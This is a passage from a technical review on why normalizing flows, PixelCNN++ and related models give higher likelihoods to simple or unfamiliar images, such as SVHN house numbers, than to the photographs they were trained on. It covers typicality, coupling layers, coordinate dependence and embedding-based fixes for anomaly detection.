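The earlier collection of half plain and half rough images is an extreme case. Plain images score about 3.4 bits per dimension and rough ones about 6.7, so the entropy is about 5.0, but practically no images in the collection score near that value. Under the formal definition with N = 1 and a small margin, every image in the collection would be atypical. Long sequences of images would still be typical, because they contain nearly equal numbers of both kinds. For the same reason, the typicality test can work on batches of photographs when it fails on single ones.

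The probability mass at a given density level is the density multiplied by the volume of all the images at that level. In a bell curve, this product is large at only one level. For photographs, the increase in volume at lower densities nearly offsets the fall in density across the whole range, so the product is large at many levels. Guth and colleagues conclude from their estimates of local dimension that the mass immediately around a plain photograph is of the same order of magnitude as the mass around a textured one.

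The simple distribution that reproduces the Gumbel curve does this too, although it is the same in every direction. If the distances from its centre follow an exponential distribution with an average of 55 units, samples at about 30 and about 60 units are both common, although the density at 30 is roughly 10⁹²⁴ times as high as at 60.

High density alone therefore doesn't make an image rare. Models of photographs should generate plain scenes about as often as the scenes occur in the data, however dense they are, because they fill enough volume to hold that much probability. Cartoons may be missing from the samples even though they are no denser than some real photographs. The densest set of ImageNet images from Karczewski and colleagues averaged −2.74 bits per dimension, while the plainest photograph scored by Guth and colleagues converts to −4.3. The comparison is rough, since one model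 used colour and the other greyscale, but it suggests that cartoons are missing because they take up too little volume for their density to make up for it.

House numbers are a similar case. When Bomatter and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 test images together with the house numbers in the SVHN test set, both the most probable and the least probable images came from CIFAR-10. The density of a house number therefore falls within the range of densities for the photographs the model was built to generate, so you can't tell from its density alone that the model would almost never produce one.

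## How much of the ranking comes from the networks rather than the data?

Zhang and colleagues base their explanation of the reversal on the assumption that the source of CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, would never produce a house number. If this is right, a high density at a house number is an estimation error. They call the assumption "untestable" but find it more plausible than the alternatives.

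### The case for estimation error

The error can involve very little probability. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the true distribution gives equal probability to each of a million images and none to 100 others. If a model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability evenly from the million to the 100, each of the 100 has a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than each of the million. The model then ranks the impossible images first. Yet the average log-likelihood of real images falls by only 0.0001 nats, and 9,999 of every 10,000 samples still come from the million.

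Zhang and colleagues also argue against the typicality account, which holds that images of house numbers have a high density under CIFAR-10's true distribution. That account requires the distributions behind the two datasets to overlap. If they did, Zhang and colleagues argue, no detector could separate the datasets perfectly, even with exact knowledge of the true distribution, because some images could have come from either. It would also mean that a wrong model could detect unfamiliar images better than a perfect one.

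They demonstrated the second consequence with two Glow models. They treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, generated 40,000 images from it, and trained a smaller Glow on those images for only 50 epochs. The small model fit new images from the large model worse than the large model did, averaging 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45. But it was better at telling these images from CelebA portraits, with an AUROC of 98% compared with 96% for the large model.

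I don't think either consequence weakens the typicality account much. If one CIFAR-10 image in a million were a house number, a detector that flagged every house number would wrongly flag only that one in a million, which wouldn't matter in practice. The Glow experiment shows that the best density isn't always the best detector, which supporters of typicality already believe.

A more damaging objection of theirs is that small size and high total probability don't single out the typical set. For a biased coin like the earlier one, the typical set leaves out the sequence of all heads. If we replace one typical sequence with all heads, the new set is the same size and has a slightly higher total probability. The usual reason for flagging whatever lies outside the typical set applies just as well to the new set, so it can't explain why all heads should count as foreign and the removed sequence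 shouldn't.

The networks can rank the unfamiliar images last. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST in the ordinary way and also with an extra term that lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits. With the extra term, the AUROC rose from 9.7% to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of test clothes fell from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, a drop of about 0.02 bits per dimension. PixelCNN++ can therefore fit the clothes nearly as well while ranking digits last, but ordinary training doesn't produce this ranking.

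### How flows predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the error to the layers that make up Glow and its predecessor RealNVP. Each coupling layer divides the pixel values into two groups. It leaves one group unchanged and feeds it to a small network, which outputs a prediction m and a scale s for every value in the other group. The layer then replaces each value x in that other group with:

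new value = (x − m) · eˢ

The layer adds the sum of its s values to the log-likelihood through the Jacobian term, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies any error in the prediction, and large outputs have a low density under the bell curve at the end of the flow. A large s therefore raises the log-likelihood only where the prediction is accurate.

Suppose the predictions are typically off by 1 step of pixel value in a plain sky and by 32 steps in gravel. The best scale brings the typical error to about 1 in both cases, so the scale is 32 times as large for the sky. Each predicted value in the sky therefore adds 5 more bits (log₂ 32) to the log-likelihood than one in the gravel.

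The network can predict hidden pixels accurately without information about what the picture shows, because the usual checkerboard pattern gives each hidden pixel visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels tend to match. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on Fashion-MNIST and displayed the outputs of its layers. The predictions were as close for handwritten digits as for clothes, and the scales were largest in backgrounds and other areas of uniform colour.

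Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the checkerboard with halves, so that layers alternated between changing the bottom of the image using only the top and changing the top using the bottom. Nothing in Fashion-MNIST would help a network predict one half of a digit from the other, so the first layer predicted badly. But the second and third layers reproduced the hidden halves of digits almost perfectly. They could do this because the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer then uses that information. The researchers call this co-adaptation. It gives the flow a second way to predict hidden pixels in images of any kind.

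If these mechanisms cause the reversal, blocking them should weaken it. One modification, the cycle-mask, divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one, so information has to pass through several layers before it returns to where it started. The other makes the small network compress its input to a few numbers, so that it can't simply copy the input to its output.

Both modifications ranked clothes above digits on average, whereas an ordinary RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST had an AUROC of only 10.8% against MNIST. With a bottleneck of 10 numbers, some of the predictions for a digit resembled clothes. As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of the digits fell while the likelihood of the clothes stayed the same. The data evidently don't determine where digits rank, because models that fit the clothes equally well ranked the digits differently.

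The modifications worked less well on colour images. In flows trained on CelebA portraits, each modification brought the likelihoods of portraits and house numbers close together, but house numbers still had slightly higher likelihoods. Kirichenko and colleagues show these results as histograms and give no AUROC for the modified flows.

They also prove that the training objective alone can't determine the ranking. For any bounded density, any finite training set and any finite set of other images, there is another density that has the same values at the training images and is as high as you like at the others. The density in their proof is zero almost everywhere else, so testing it on held-out images would immediately show that it is wrong. The example with a million images is more convincing, because no test set of ordinary size could detect a change of one ten-thousandth in the probabilities.

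A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) agreed that some conclusions in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* were too general, and the paper focuses on flows with coupling layers, according to its published abstract. PixelCNN++ has no coupling layers and still ranks house numbers above photographs, so these layers can't be the whole cause. Co-adaptation between coupling layers can't explain the ranking in PixelCNN++, but the part of the explanation about neighbouring pixels still applies, because PixelCNN++ also predicts pixels largely from their neighbours and assigns high probabilities where neighbours match.

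### Low-level features that all photographs share

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) give a related explanation that puts more weight on the images. Photographs of almost anything have similar local statistics, such as small differences between neighbouring pixels. Schirrmeister and colleagues argue that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position, learn these statistics from any collection of photographs, and that the statistics account for most of the likelihood.

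Their simplest test used no network. They measured how much each pixel differed from the average of its neighbours, made a histogram of these differences, and summed the resulting log-probabilities over each image. The total isn't a proper likelihood, but its rank correlation with the likelihoods from a CIFAR-10 Glow was above 0.83. They also trained a Glow that treats an image as 16 unrelated patches of 8 × 8 pixels, so it can't represent any structure larger than a patch. Its likelihoods correlated with those of the full Glow at above 0.95.

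In another test, Schirrmeister and colleagues separated texture from content using the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. People recognise the objects from the image that supplied the phases. But the likelihood of the mixture had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

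The collection used for training made surprisingly little difference. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures, ranked images in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair. The scores were often close too:

| Glow trained on | Bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension on SVHN |
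|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 3.41 | 2.34 |
| The dataset it was tested on | 3.40 | 2.07 |

Training on CIFAR-10 itself saved only 0.01 bits per dimension. CIFAR-10's photographs came from Tiny Images, but Schirrmeister and colleagues report that leaving them out didn't substantially change the results.

Glow processes an image at three scales and sets aside part of its output at each, so coarse structure can also be separated from fine structure. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the last-scale output of one image with the earlier outputs of another, the object in the result came entirely from the image that supplied the last scale. Yet the earlier scales dominated the total likelihood. For models trained on different datasets, the average correlation was 0.99 between the full likelihoods but only 0.26 between the last-scale contributions. The part of the score that depends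 on the training set is too small to affect the ranking much.

The ranking may still be correct. Most of the bits in a photograph describe fine detail, so even a perfect model's score would depend mainly on how predictable that detail is. But the agreement between a Glow trained on house numbers (SVHN) and one trained on photographs does look like an error. Under SVHN's true distribution, almost any photograph of an animal should have a density of zero, so there is no basis for ranking one above another.

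To see how much convolution contributes, Schirrmeister and colleagues built a Glow with fully connected layers, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Trained on Fashion-MNIST, it had an AUROC of 81% against MNIST, compared with 15% for the convolutional version. It also fitted the clothing images much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. The change of design mattered much less on colour photographs. A fully connected Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.86 with the convolutional one.

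Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, got the reversal without a neural network. They fitted a single Gaussian to CIFAR-10, using only the average image and the covariances between pixel values. Its AUROC against SVHN was 2%, worse than PixelCNN++'s 16%. A Gaussian fitted to CelebA had an AUROC of 3% against SVHN.

Correlations between pixels are therefore enough to produce the reversal, without convolution, coupling layers or many layers of any kind. But a bell curve is a crude model of photographs, so this result doesn't rule out an error in the models. It suggests that any model that captures pixel correlations much better than it captures objects is likely to make the same error.

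### Training on the least probable images

Lu and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the training data by removing nearly all of it. They retrained Glow, iGPT and PixelCNN++, each on the tenth of CIFAR-10 that it had rated least probable, and then on only its lowest-rated image, which was the same very complex photograph for all three.

The table shows how closely each new network's ranking of the CIFAR-10 test images matched the ranking from the same design trained on all the data. Where there are two figures, they come from points far apart in training.

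| Network | Untrained | Trained on the lowest tenth | Trained on one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 |
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 and 0.13 |

Glow and iGPT models, each trained on a single cluttered photograph, ranked thousands of unseen photographs from simple to complex in nearly the usual order. The true distribution of a one-image dataset puts all its probability on that image and none on any test photograph, so the data provide no order to learn. The order must come from the network and how it generalises.

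The order arises differently in each design. Glow already shows it moderately with random weights, before any training, and Lu and colleagues suggest that training sharpens it. The untrained iGPT shows essentially none, so its order develops during training, even when the training set is one image. PixelCNN++ is an exception because, after training on one image, it ranked test photographs more by how closely they resembled that image, apparently in colour and texture, than by how simple they were. Lu and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted. Training a deep network on an image therefore doesn't always produce a preference for simple images.

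Even a single image also gives a network many examples to learn from, since a 32 × 32 photograph contains 625 overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, even in a cluttered photograph. A network that applies the same weights at every position could learn this regularity from one image and then assign high densities where neighbouring pixels match most closely, as in a clear sky. This would fit the findings of Schirrmeister and colleagues, but Lu and colleagues didn't test it and leave the cause open.

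If Glow ranks simple images first whatever it trains on, as the retraining results suggest, then we can learn almost nothing about CIFAR-10 from finding that order in a Glow trained on it. Agreement between models trained on separate halves of ImageNet is weak evidence about ImageNet for the same reason.

But a biased network can still rank images correctly. In the earlier collection of half plain and half rough images, the true density is far higher for every typical plain image than for any typical rough one, so a network that always ranked simple images first would get this order right without learning it from the data. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the scores. The Glow trained on Tiny Images and the one trained on SVHN order images almost identically, yet their average scores on house numbers differ by 0.27 bits per dimension, or about 830 bits per image.

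### A limit on how far a model can overrate an image

The size of the scores gives much firmer evidence, at least for photographs from the training source. Let p be the true distribution of whole-number images and q a model whose probabilities add up to 1. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the factor by which the model overrates an image. Averaged over images from the source, it is:

sum of p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = sum of q(x) ≤ 1

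Both sums run over the images the source can produce. Since the ratio can't be negative and its average is at most 1, the chance that the model overrates a new image from the source by k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Statisticians call this the no-hypercompression inequality.

Suppose PixelCNN++ scores a plain CIFAR-10 test photograph at 1 bit per dimension, or 3,072 bits in total. The model has only about a one-in-a-million chance of overrating a test photograph by 20 bits or more, so this photograph's true probability is almost certainly at least 2⁻³⁰⁹². If plain photographs make up 1% of the source, the model can't overrate all of them by more than log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits each, which is about 0.002 bits per dimension.

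So the high probabilities of plain photographs within CIFAR-10 are real, whatever biases the network has. This isn't guaranteed for the energy model of Guth and colleagues, whose total probability may not be exactly 1. The ranking within the dataset could be wrong only if the models severely underrate textured photographs. They do underrate some images. A later model compresses CIFAR-10 better, which suggests that PixelCNN++ uses at least 0.55 bits per dimension more than necessary on average. But the order would be reversed only if gravel and foliage were more predictable than clear sky, through some regularity that no network has found, which seems very unlikely.

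The inequality doesn't limit how much the model can overrate images outside the source. If p(x) is zero at every house number, those images don't enter the average, and the model can overrate them by any amount as long as their total mass stays small. The biases that Kirichenko and colleagues and Lu and colleagues found can decide the ranking there. In the experiments, the order within CIFAR-10 and the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN look like the same phenomenon, but the evidence that the order within CIFAR-10 is correct doesn't extend to the reversal.

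An unexpected ranking of unfamiliar images isn't always an error either. Wang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution, so they could check other models' densities against lower bounds on the true ones. They made unfamiliar images by setting half of the autoencoder's code to zero, which moves the code towards the densest part of its distribution. The autoencoder gave these images higher densities than its ordinary samples. PixelCNN++, trained on 80,000 ordinary samples, correctly did the same.

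An energy model trained on the same samples also rated the altered images higher on average, but its scores for the two groups overlapped far more than they should have. Similar energy models had attracted attention because they gave house numbers lower densities than CIFAR-10 photographs, which looked like an improvement. The test suggests that such a model can rank house numbers below photographs and still be less accurate than PixelCNN++. Where a model ranks house numbers is therefore a poor measure of how well it estimates densities.

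### Two explanations of where flows favour simple images

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, attribute the high likelihood of simple images mainly to the latent density, the part of a flow's likelihood that comes from the noise values rather than the Jacobian term. They propose that simple images map to the densest part of the latent space, close to the centre of the bell curve.

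They tested this on 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images, which they simplified by averaging blocks of pixels and made more complex by adding small patches of weak noise. In all five flow designs they tried, the latent density rose as the images became simpler. In the three designs whose Jacobian term can vary from image to image, that term rose too.

Osada and colleagues apply the same idea to the distance test for typicality. In their Glow, images of house numbers landed about as far from the centre as typical CIFAR-10 photographs, and the test had an AUROC of only 47.9%. They suggest that house numbers would land much further out because they are unfamiliar, but that their simplicity happens to pull them back to the typical distance. We can't observe where house numbers would land if they weren't simple. The same test also worked better with the Glow of Choi and colleagues, so the coincidence may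 be specific to one model.

Their theoretical argument starts from an experiment. They chose random points close to an image's position in latent space, turned them back into images, and measured how much the pixels changed. The average squared change grew roughly exponentially with the image's complexity C(x), its compressed size per pixel value. Combined with a standard inequality, this gives:

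(ε²/L²) · (1 − P) ≤ constant · e^C(x)

L is the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances near the image, and P is the probability of a ball of radius ε around its latent position. For a simple image the right side is small, so P or L has to be large. Osada and colleagues conclude that the flow maps simple images to dense regions of the latent space, where P is larger, and that a larger L also allows these images to have larger Jacobian terms.

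The step about dense regions is doubtful because a small ball in 3,072 dimensions has almost no probability anywhere, even at the centre of the bell curve. So 1 − P is almost exactly 1 for both simple and complex images, and the inequality restricts only L. This reading points to the Jacobian term.

Lu and colleagues found this in Glow. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by total likelihood, by Jacobian term and by latent density. The total likelihood ranking had a correlation of 0.9975 with the Jacobian ranking, but only 0.588 with the latent density ranking. The Jacobian and latent density rankings had a correlation of 0.537 with each other, which agrees with Osada and colleagues' observation that the two terms rise together.

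The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the flow's design determines how much of the preference for simple images comes from the latent density and how much from the Jacobian term. Osada and colleagues report that, of their five designs, the latent density responds least to complexity in Glow and most in the two designs with a fixed Jacobian term, where only the latent density can vary between images.

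The coupling-layer formula gives the sky a higher density than the gravel whether the scale is adjustable or fixed, because the sky's pixels are easier to predict. With an adjustable scale, the layer magnifies small errors in the sky more than large errors in the gravel, so both end up at about the same size. The latent density is then the same for both, and the sky's advantage of 5 bits per value appears entirely in the Jacobian term. If the design instead fixes the scale at one eighth for every image, an error of 1 step becomes 0.125 and an error of 32 steps becomes 4. The Jacobian term is then the same for both, but the bell curve gives the sky value a log-density higher by (4² − 0.125²)/2, or about 8 nats (11.5 bits).

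This also counts against Osada and colleagues' claim that the concentration of density in latent space is the underlying cause. A flow could represent the same distribution of images using uniform noise in latent space. The advantage of simple images would then come entirely from the Jacobian term.

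## Does the ranking depend on measuring density in pixels?

A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates that measure the volume. Suppose every pixel value x in a collection of CIFAR-sized images is random and uniform between 0 and 1. All the images then have the same density. Now store each value as its square, y = x². This loses no information, because taking the square root recovers x. But the values from 0.10 to 0.11 now occupy a range only 0.0021 wide, while those from 0.90 to 0.91 occupy a range 0.0181 wide. Both ranges still hold 1% of the probability, so the dark values have become denser than the bright ones. In general:

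density of y = 1/(2x)

The density is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9, a ratio of 9. An image with 0.1 at every position now has 9³⁰⁷² (about 10²⁹³¹) times the density of one with 0.9 at every position, although the two are still equally common.

Image files already involve a choice like this. Most store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light's intensity, which gives dark shades a larger share of the 256 steps. Converting a file back to intensity would divide the density by 2.2 · x^1.2 for each value x, so white areas would lose 1.2 bits per dimension relative to mid-grey ones. That is nearly one standard deviation of Guth and colleagues' ImageNet scores, so many photographs would change rank, and very dark ones would rise. But the plainest photographs score 11.4 bits per dimension higher than the most textured ones, so the two ends of the ranking would mostly stay the same.

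Many other conversions don't change the ranking. Rewriting an image as a sum of waves, as wavelet coefficients, or as brightness plus two colour values is a linear operation, which stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. Ranking images of gravel above images of clear sky would take an unusual change of coordinates that stretches volume much more around smooth images than around rough ones.

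### Any ranking is possible in some coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that such coordinates always exist. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an image counts as an anomaly shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent formats stores it. A perfect classifier satisfies this principle, since a cat is still a cat in another file format, but a cut-off on density doesn't.

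Their main construction changes only one coordinate. Let p(x) be the true density, positive everywhere, and let s(x) be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Keep every pixel value except the last, and stretch the last one by a factor of p(x)/s(x). The change-of-variables formula then gives:

new density = p(x) ÷ [p(x)/s(x)] = s(x)

If an image of sky has a density of 1,000 and an image of gravel has a density of 1, stretching the last coordinate a thousandfold around the sky and shrinking it a thousandfold around the gravel swaps their densities. Choosing s(x) = 1 gives every image the same density, so neither a density cut-off nor the typicality test can flag any of them.

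Requiring a particular overall distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh show that for any two points in two or more dimensions, some continuous, reversible map exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map first makes the distribution uniform. It then rotates a small region containing both points by 180 degrees around their midpoint, with the rotation decreasing to zero at the region's edge, and undoes the first step. The rotation keeps the distribution uniform, so no test of the overall distribution could detect the exchange.

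These coordinates are contrived, and the paper concedes that people rarely tamper with inputs to manipulate their density. Its last example uses ordinary colour values. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, nearly all the others are various shades of near-black, and one in 10,000 is a slightly lighter dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the near-black pixels are spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times that of the white ones, so the two kinds have the same density, and a density cut-off would flag only the dark grey pixels.

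### Whole-number probabilities don't depend on labels

The last example still works if the colours are whole numbers, so it doesn't depend on a unit of volume. The near-black pixels then share 1,000 colours and the white pixels have only one, so white is as probable as any one shade of near-black.

Squaring whole-number pixel values turns 25 into 625 and 26 into 676, but like any relabelling, it leaves each image's probability unchanged. Models that assign probabilities to whole-number values still rank simple images first, so coordinate dependence can't be the whole explanation. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 that treats each pixel value as one of a list of separate categories, and it gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs. PixelCNN++, which also assigns probabilities to whole numbers, ranks simple images first too.

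Le Lan and Dinh answer that dividing the inputs into discrete values is also an arbitrary choice. They have a point, because relabelling the values before rounding does matter. If a camera rounded x² to 256 even steps instead of x, a step near x = 0.1 would cover nine times as wide a range of brightness as a step near x = 0.9, and the factor of 9 per value would return as a ratio of probabilities. But the CIFAR-10 images are already rounded. In the existing files, gravel comes in far more distinguishable versions than clear sky, and renaming the values doesn't change how many there are.

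The reversal between datasets depends less on the coordinates. In the condition that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derived for it, a relabelling changes the difference in entropy but not the divergence between the two distributions, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point. A relabelling would have to stretch volume about 2.1 times as much per pixel value around house numbers as around photographs to cancel the lead of 1.08 bits per dimension that Glow gives house numbers. Relabelling brightness alone is unlikely to do this, because house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average brightness.

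If CIFAR-10's source never produces a house number, a perfect model gives house numbers a density of zero. They then rank last in any ordinary coordinates, because changing coordinates leaves a zero density at zero. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that the two datasets may be disjoint, but note that adding even a little Gaussian noise makes them overlap.

This overlap is too small to support their argument. Suppose a house number lies 5 units from the nearest photograph the source can produce, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 steps of pixel value. The density at the house number is then at least 5²/(2 × 0.01²) = 125,000 nats, or 59 bits per dimension, below the highest density the noise allows. That density is positive, but far below the density of any ordinary photograph.

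### Scoring the code instead of the image

Learned coordinates might be better than pixels for judging what is typical. Krusinga and colleagues tried this with their GANs, which had given 1s higher pixel densities than other digits, and digits higher densities than photographs. They labelled each generated image with the density of its code, P(z), without the Jacobian factor that converts this into a density over images, then trained a new regressor on these labels.

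The rankings became much closer to what a person would expect. The top MNIST digits were now varied. Under a model trained on CIFAR-10, the 1,024 highest-scoring images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST combined were all photographs, and most digits scored lower than most photographs. The top photographs showed a clear object filling much of the frame, and the bottom ones included a car with its hood open and aeroplanes against a green sky.

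The new score, P(z), depends only on how far a code lies from the centre, because the codes follow a bell curve. It leaves out the Jacobian factor, so it no longer accounts for how tightly the generator packs images together in pixel space, which had favoured plain skies and 1s. It is a density over codes, so adding it up over a region of pixel space doesn't give the probability of the images there.

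The ranking also depends on how the GAN arranges its codes. As in Le Lan and Dinh's exchange of two points, rearranging the codes inside the bell curve and adjusting the generator to match gives a GAN that produces the same images equally often but scores them differently. Ordinary GAN training doesn't favor any one arrangement. For this experiment, Krusinga and colleagues added a second training goal, which required another network to recover the code from the generated image. They hoped this would give the codes more structure. But rearranged codes could be just as easy to recover, so the sensible rankings were observed in the experiment but aren't guaranteed.

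The new scores for MNIST were much closer together than the pixel densities, and this has a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the dataset has few unusual digits. The squared length of a 100-number code averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so log P(z) has a standard deviation of about 7 nats whatever the images show.

Leaving out the Jacobian term doesn't work reliably in flows either. In Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 Glow, latent density alone put house numbers slightly below photographs, and the Jacobian term raised them well above. But in their Glow with a fixed Jacobian term, which ranks images by latent density alone, house numbers still ranked above photographs.

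### Extracting densities from encoders

*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the Jacobian term and drops the other. It works with encoders such as I-JEPA and DINOv2, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for use in tasks such as classification. Training pushes the embeddings of two altered views of the same image to match. It also keeps the embeddings of different images spread out, since otherwise the network could give every image the same embedding.

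If this spreading makes the embeddings follow a bell curve in many dimensions, nearly all of them lie evenly spread over a sphere, so their density is almost constant. Images aren't evenly spread in pixel space, so the encoder must stretch the regions where they are crowded and compress the regions where they are sparse. The amount of stretching at an image therefore reveals how crowded its surroundings are:

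score(x) = log σ₁ + log σ₂ + … + log σᵣ

The σ's are the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian, the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes to the image in r independent directions. This stretching raises the density because the encoder maps images to codes. A GAN maps codes to images, so its stretching lowers the density.

In tests on artificial data with 64 to 512 dimensions and a known density, the score's correlation with the true log-density was between 0.64 and 0.94. Balestriero and colleagues then applied the score to existing encoders. Within ImageNet's bird classes, the highest-scoring photographs showed birds in flight and the lowest-scoring ones showed birds sitting. Handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies scored lower than ImageNet photographs with most of the encoders. Flows give digits higher densities than photographs, so the encoder score can't measure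 simplicity alone.

But a bird in flight usually has plain sky behind it, so a preference for simple images would also produce the bird result. Lu and colleagues found this preference in their I-JEPA rankings and in their DINOv2 rankings of ImageNet eagles. The Jacobian term also accounts for nearly all of Glow's ranking, so it is unsurprising that a score made from this term alone can favour the same images.

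We should also expect this preference in an encoder that has learned to ignore contrast. Fading a photograph halfway to grey leaves such an encoder's embedding of it unchanged. Any small change to the faded photograph's pixels is twice as large relative to the remaining contrast, so it moves the embedding twice as far. Every singular value doubles, and with 1,000 directions the score rises by 1,000 × log 2, or 693 nats. The faded photograph gets this higher score even if the training data contained no faded photographs.

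The theory allows for this, because Balestriero and colleagues prove that training determines the density only up to a redistribution among images with the same embedding. An encoder that ignores contrast gives no information about how often each level of contrast occurs, yet the formula still assigns more density to faded versions of an image. Much of an encoder's purpose is to discard detail, and the same applies to any detail it learns to discard.

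Park and Um (2026) present contrary evidence in *Beyond Generative Priors*. They used DINOv2 to find the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores, which were mostly birds (60%) and aeroplanes (24%), including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. A preference for simple images wouldn't rank these lowest, which is consistent with the weak correlation between DINOv2's ranking and the others on CIFAR-10. Park and Um suggest that such subjects are scarce among the web images DINOv2 was trained on.

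Rarity alone seems too small an effect to explain this. If one subject is 1,000 times rarer than another but varies in the same way, its log-density is lower by only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, whereas Balestriero and colleagues plot DINOv2's scores on an axis about 2,000 nats wide. DINOv2 evidently stretches the space around ostriches less than around most photographs, but it may do so for reasons other than rarity.

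### Training a flow on embeddings

A simpler approach is to treat the embeddings as the data. Kirichenko and colleagues ran images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which converts each image into 1,792 numbers. They trained RealNVP flows on these numbers instead of pixels. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 embeddings had an AUROC of 73% against house numbers. Flows trained on the embeddings of house numbers or celebrity portraits had AUROCs close to 100% against the other datasets. On pixels, the same kind of flow had given house numbers the highest likelihood whichever dataset it was trained on.

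The embeddings have more than half as many numbers as the pixels, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels. An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports them, although they present it as evidence that dimension matters. They reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components with a linear method and trained a RealNVP on what was left:

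| Training set, tested against SVHN | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.1% | 29.8% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.4% | 20.4% | 34.9% |
| CelebA | 12.1% | 27.5% | 47.1% |

Using fewer dimensions weakened the reversal, but even with 30 components every AUROC stayed below 50%. A flow on 1,792 well-chosen coordinates did much better than one on 30 components of the pixels, so what the coordinates represent appears to matter more than how many there are.

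Kim and colleagues also tested a flow on embeddings from ten standard collections for anomaly detection, five of images and five of text. Its likelihoods gave a higher AUROC than all six other deep detectors on nine of the ten. These were the results for images:

| Embeddings of | Flow likelihood | Best other deep detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.6% | 93.8% |
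| MVTecAD (industrial products) | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| MNIST-C (altered digits) | 89.5% | 88.4% |
| SVHN | 58.4% | 57.7% |

The 95.3% for CIFAR-10 isn't comparable with Glow's 6.4%, because the normal and anomalous images in these collections come from the same dataset. The flow was not tested on telling photographs from house numbers. The experiment also used NICE, an early flow with a fixed Jacobian term, so it can't show whether a flow with a flexible Jacobian term would cause problems on embeddings.

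Kim and colleagues attribute the good results to weaker correlations between the numbers in an embedding than between pixels. They estimate that CIFAR-10's embeddings vary in about 23 independent directions out of 512, while its pixels vary in about 11 out of 3,072. The embeddings are less redundant, but 23 out of 512 is only 4.5%, so most of the embedding is still redundant. Kirichenko and colleagues give an explanation that seems more likely, which is that the encoder has already removed most of the fine detail that dominates a pixel likelihood and kept information about what the picture shows.

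That information comes from outside the density model. EfficientNet learned which differences between images matter by training on labelled ImageNet photographs, and a flow trained only on unlabelled CIFAR-10 pixels doesn't have this information. Le Lan and Dinh also point out that keeping only the relevant information isn't enough in principle, because a reversible change to the embedding could still produce any ranking.

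In the SVHN row, all seven deep detectors had an AUROC between 52.5% and 58.4%, barely better than guessing. The most likely reason is that the encoder's embeddings hold little of what distinguishes one house number from another, and a better estimate of their density can't recover that missing information.

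## What can pixel likelihoods be used for?

Researchers have mostly tried to use pixel likelihoods for anomaly detection. Raw likelihood fails at this when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images, so most fixes subtract a second score for the same image. This score should rise with simplicity in the same way the likelihood does, so that the difference reflects only how unfamiliar the image is.

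### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from a medical problem. A program that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments should detect when a fragment comes from a species that was not in its training data. They trained a network on ten classes of bacteria to predict each DNA letter from the letters before it. The likelihood separated known from new bacteria with an AUROC of only 62.6%, because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment. In pictures of clothes and digits, the share of black pixels had a similar effect, and its correlation with the likelihood was 0.85.

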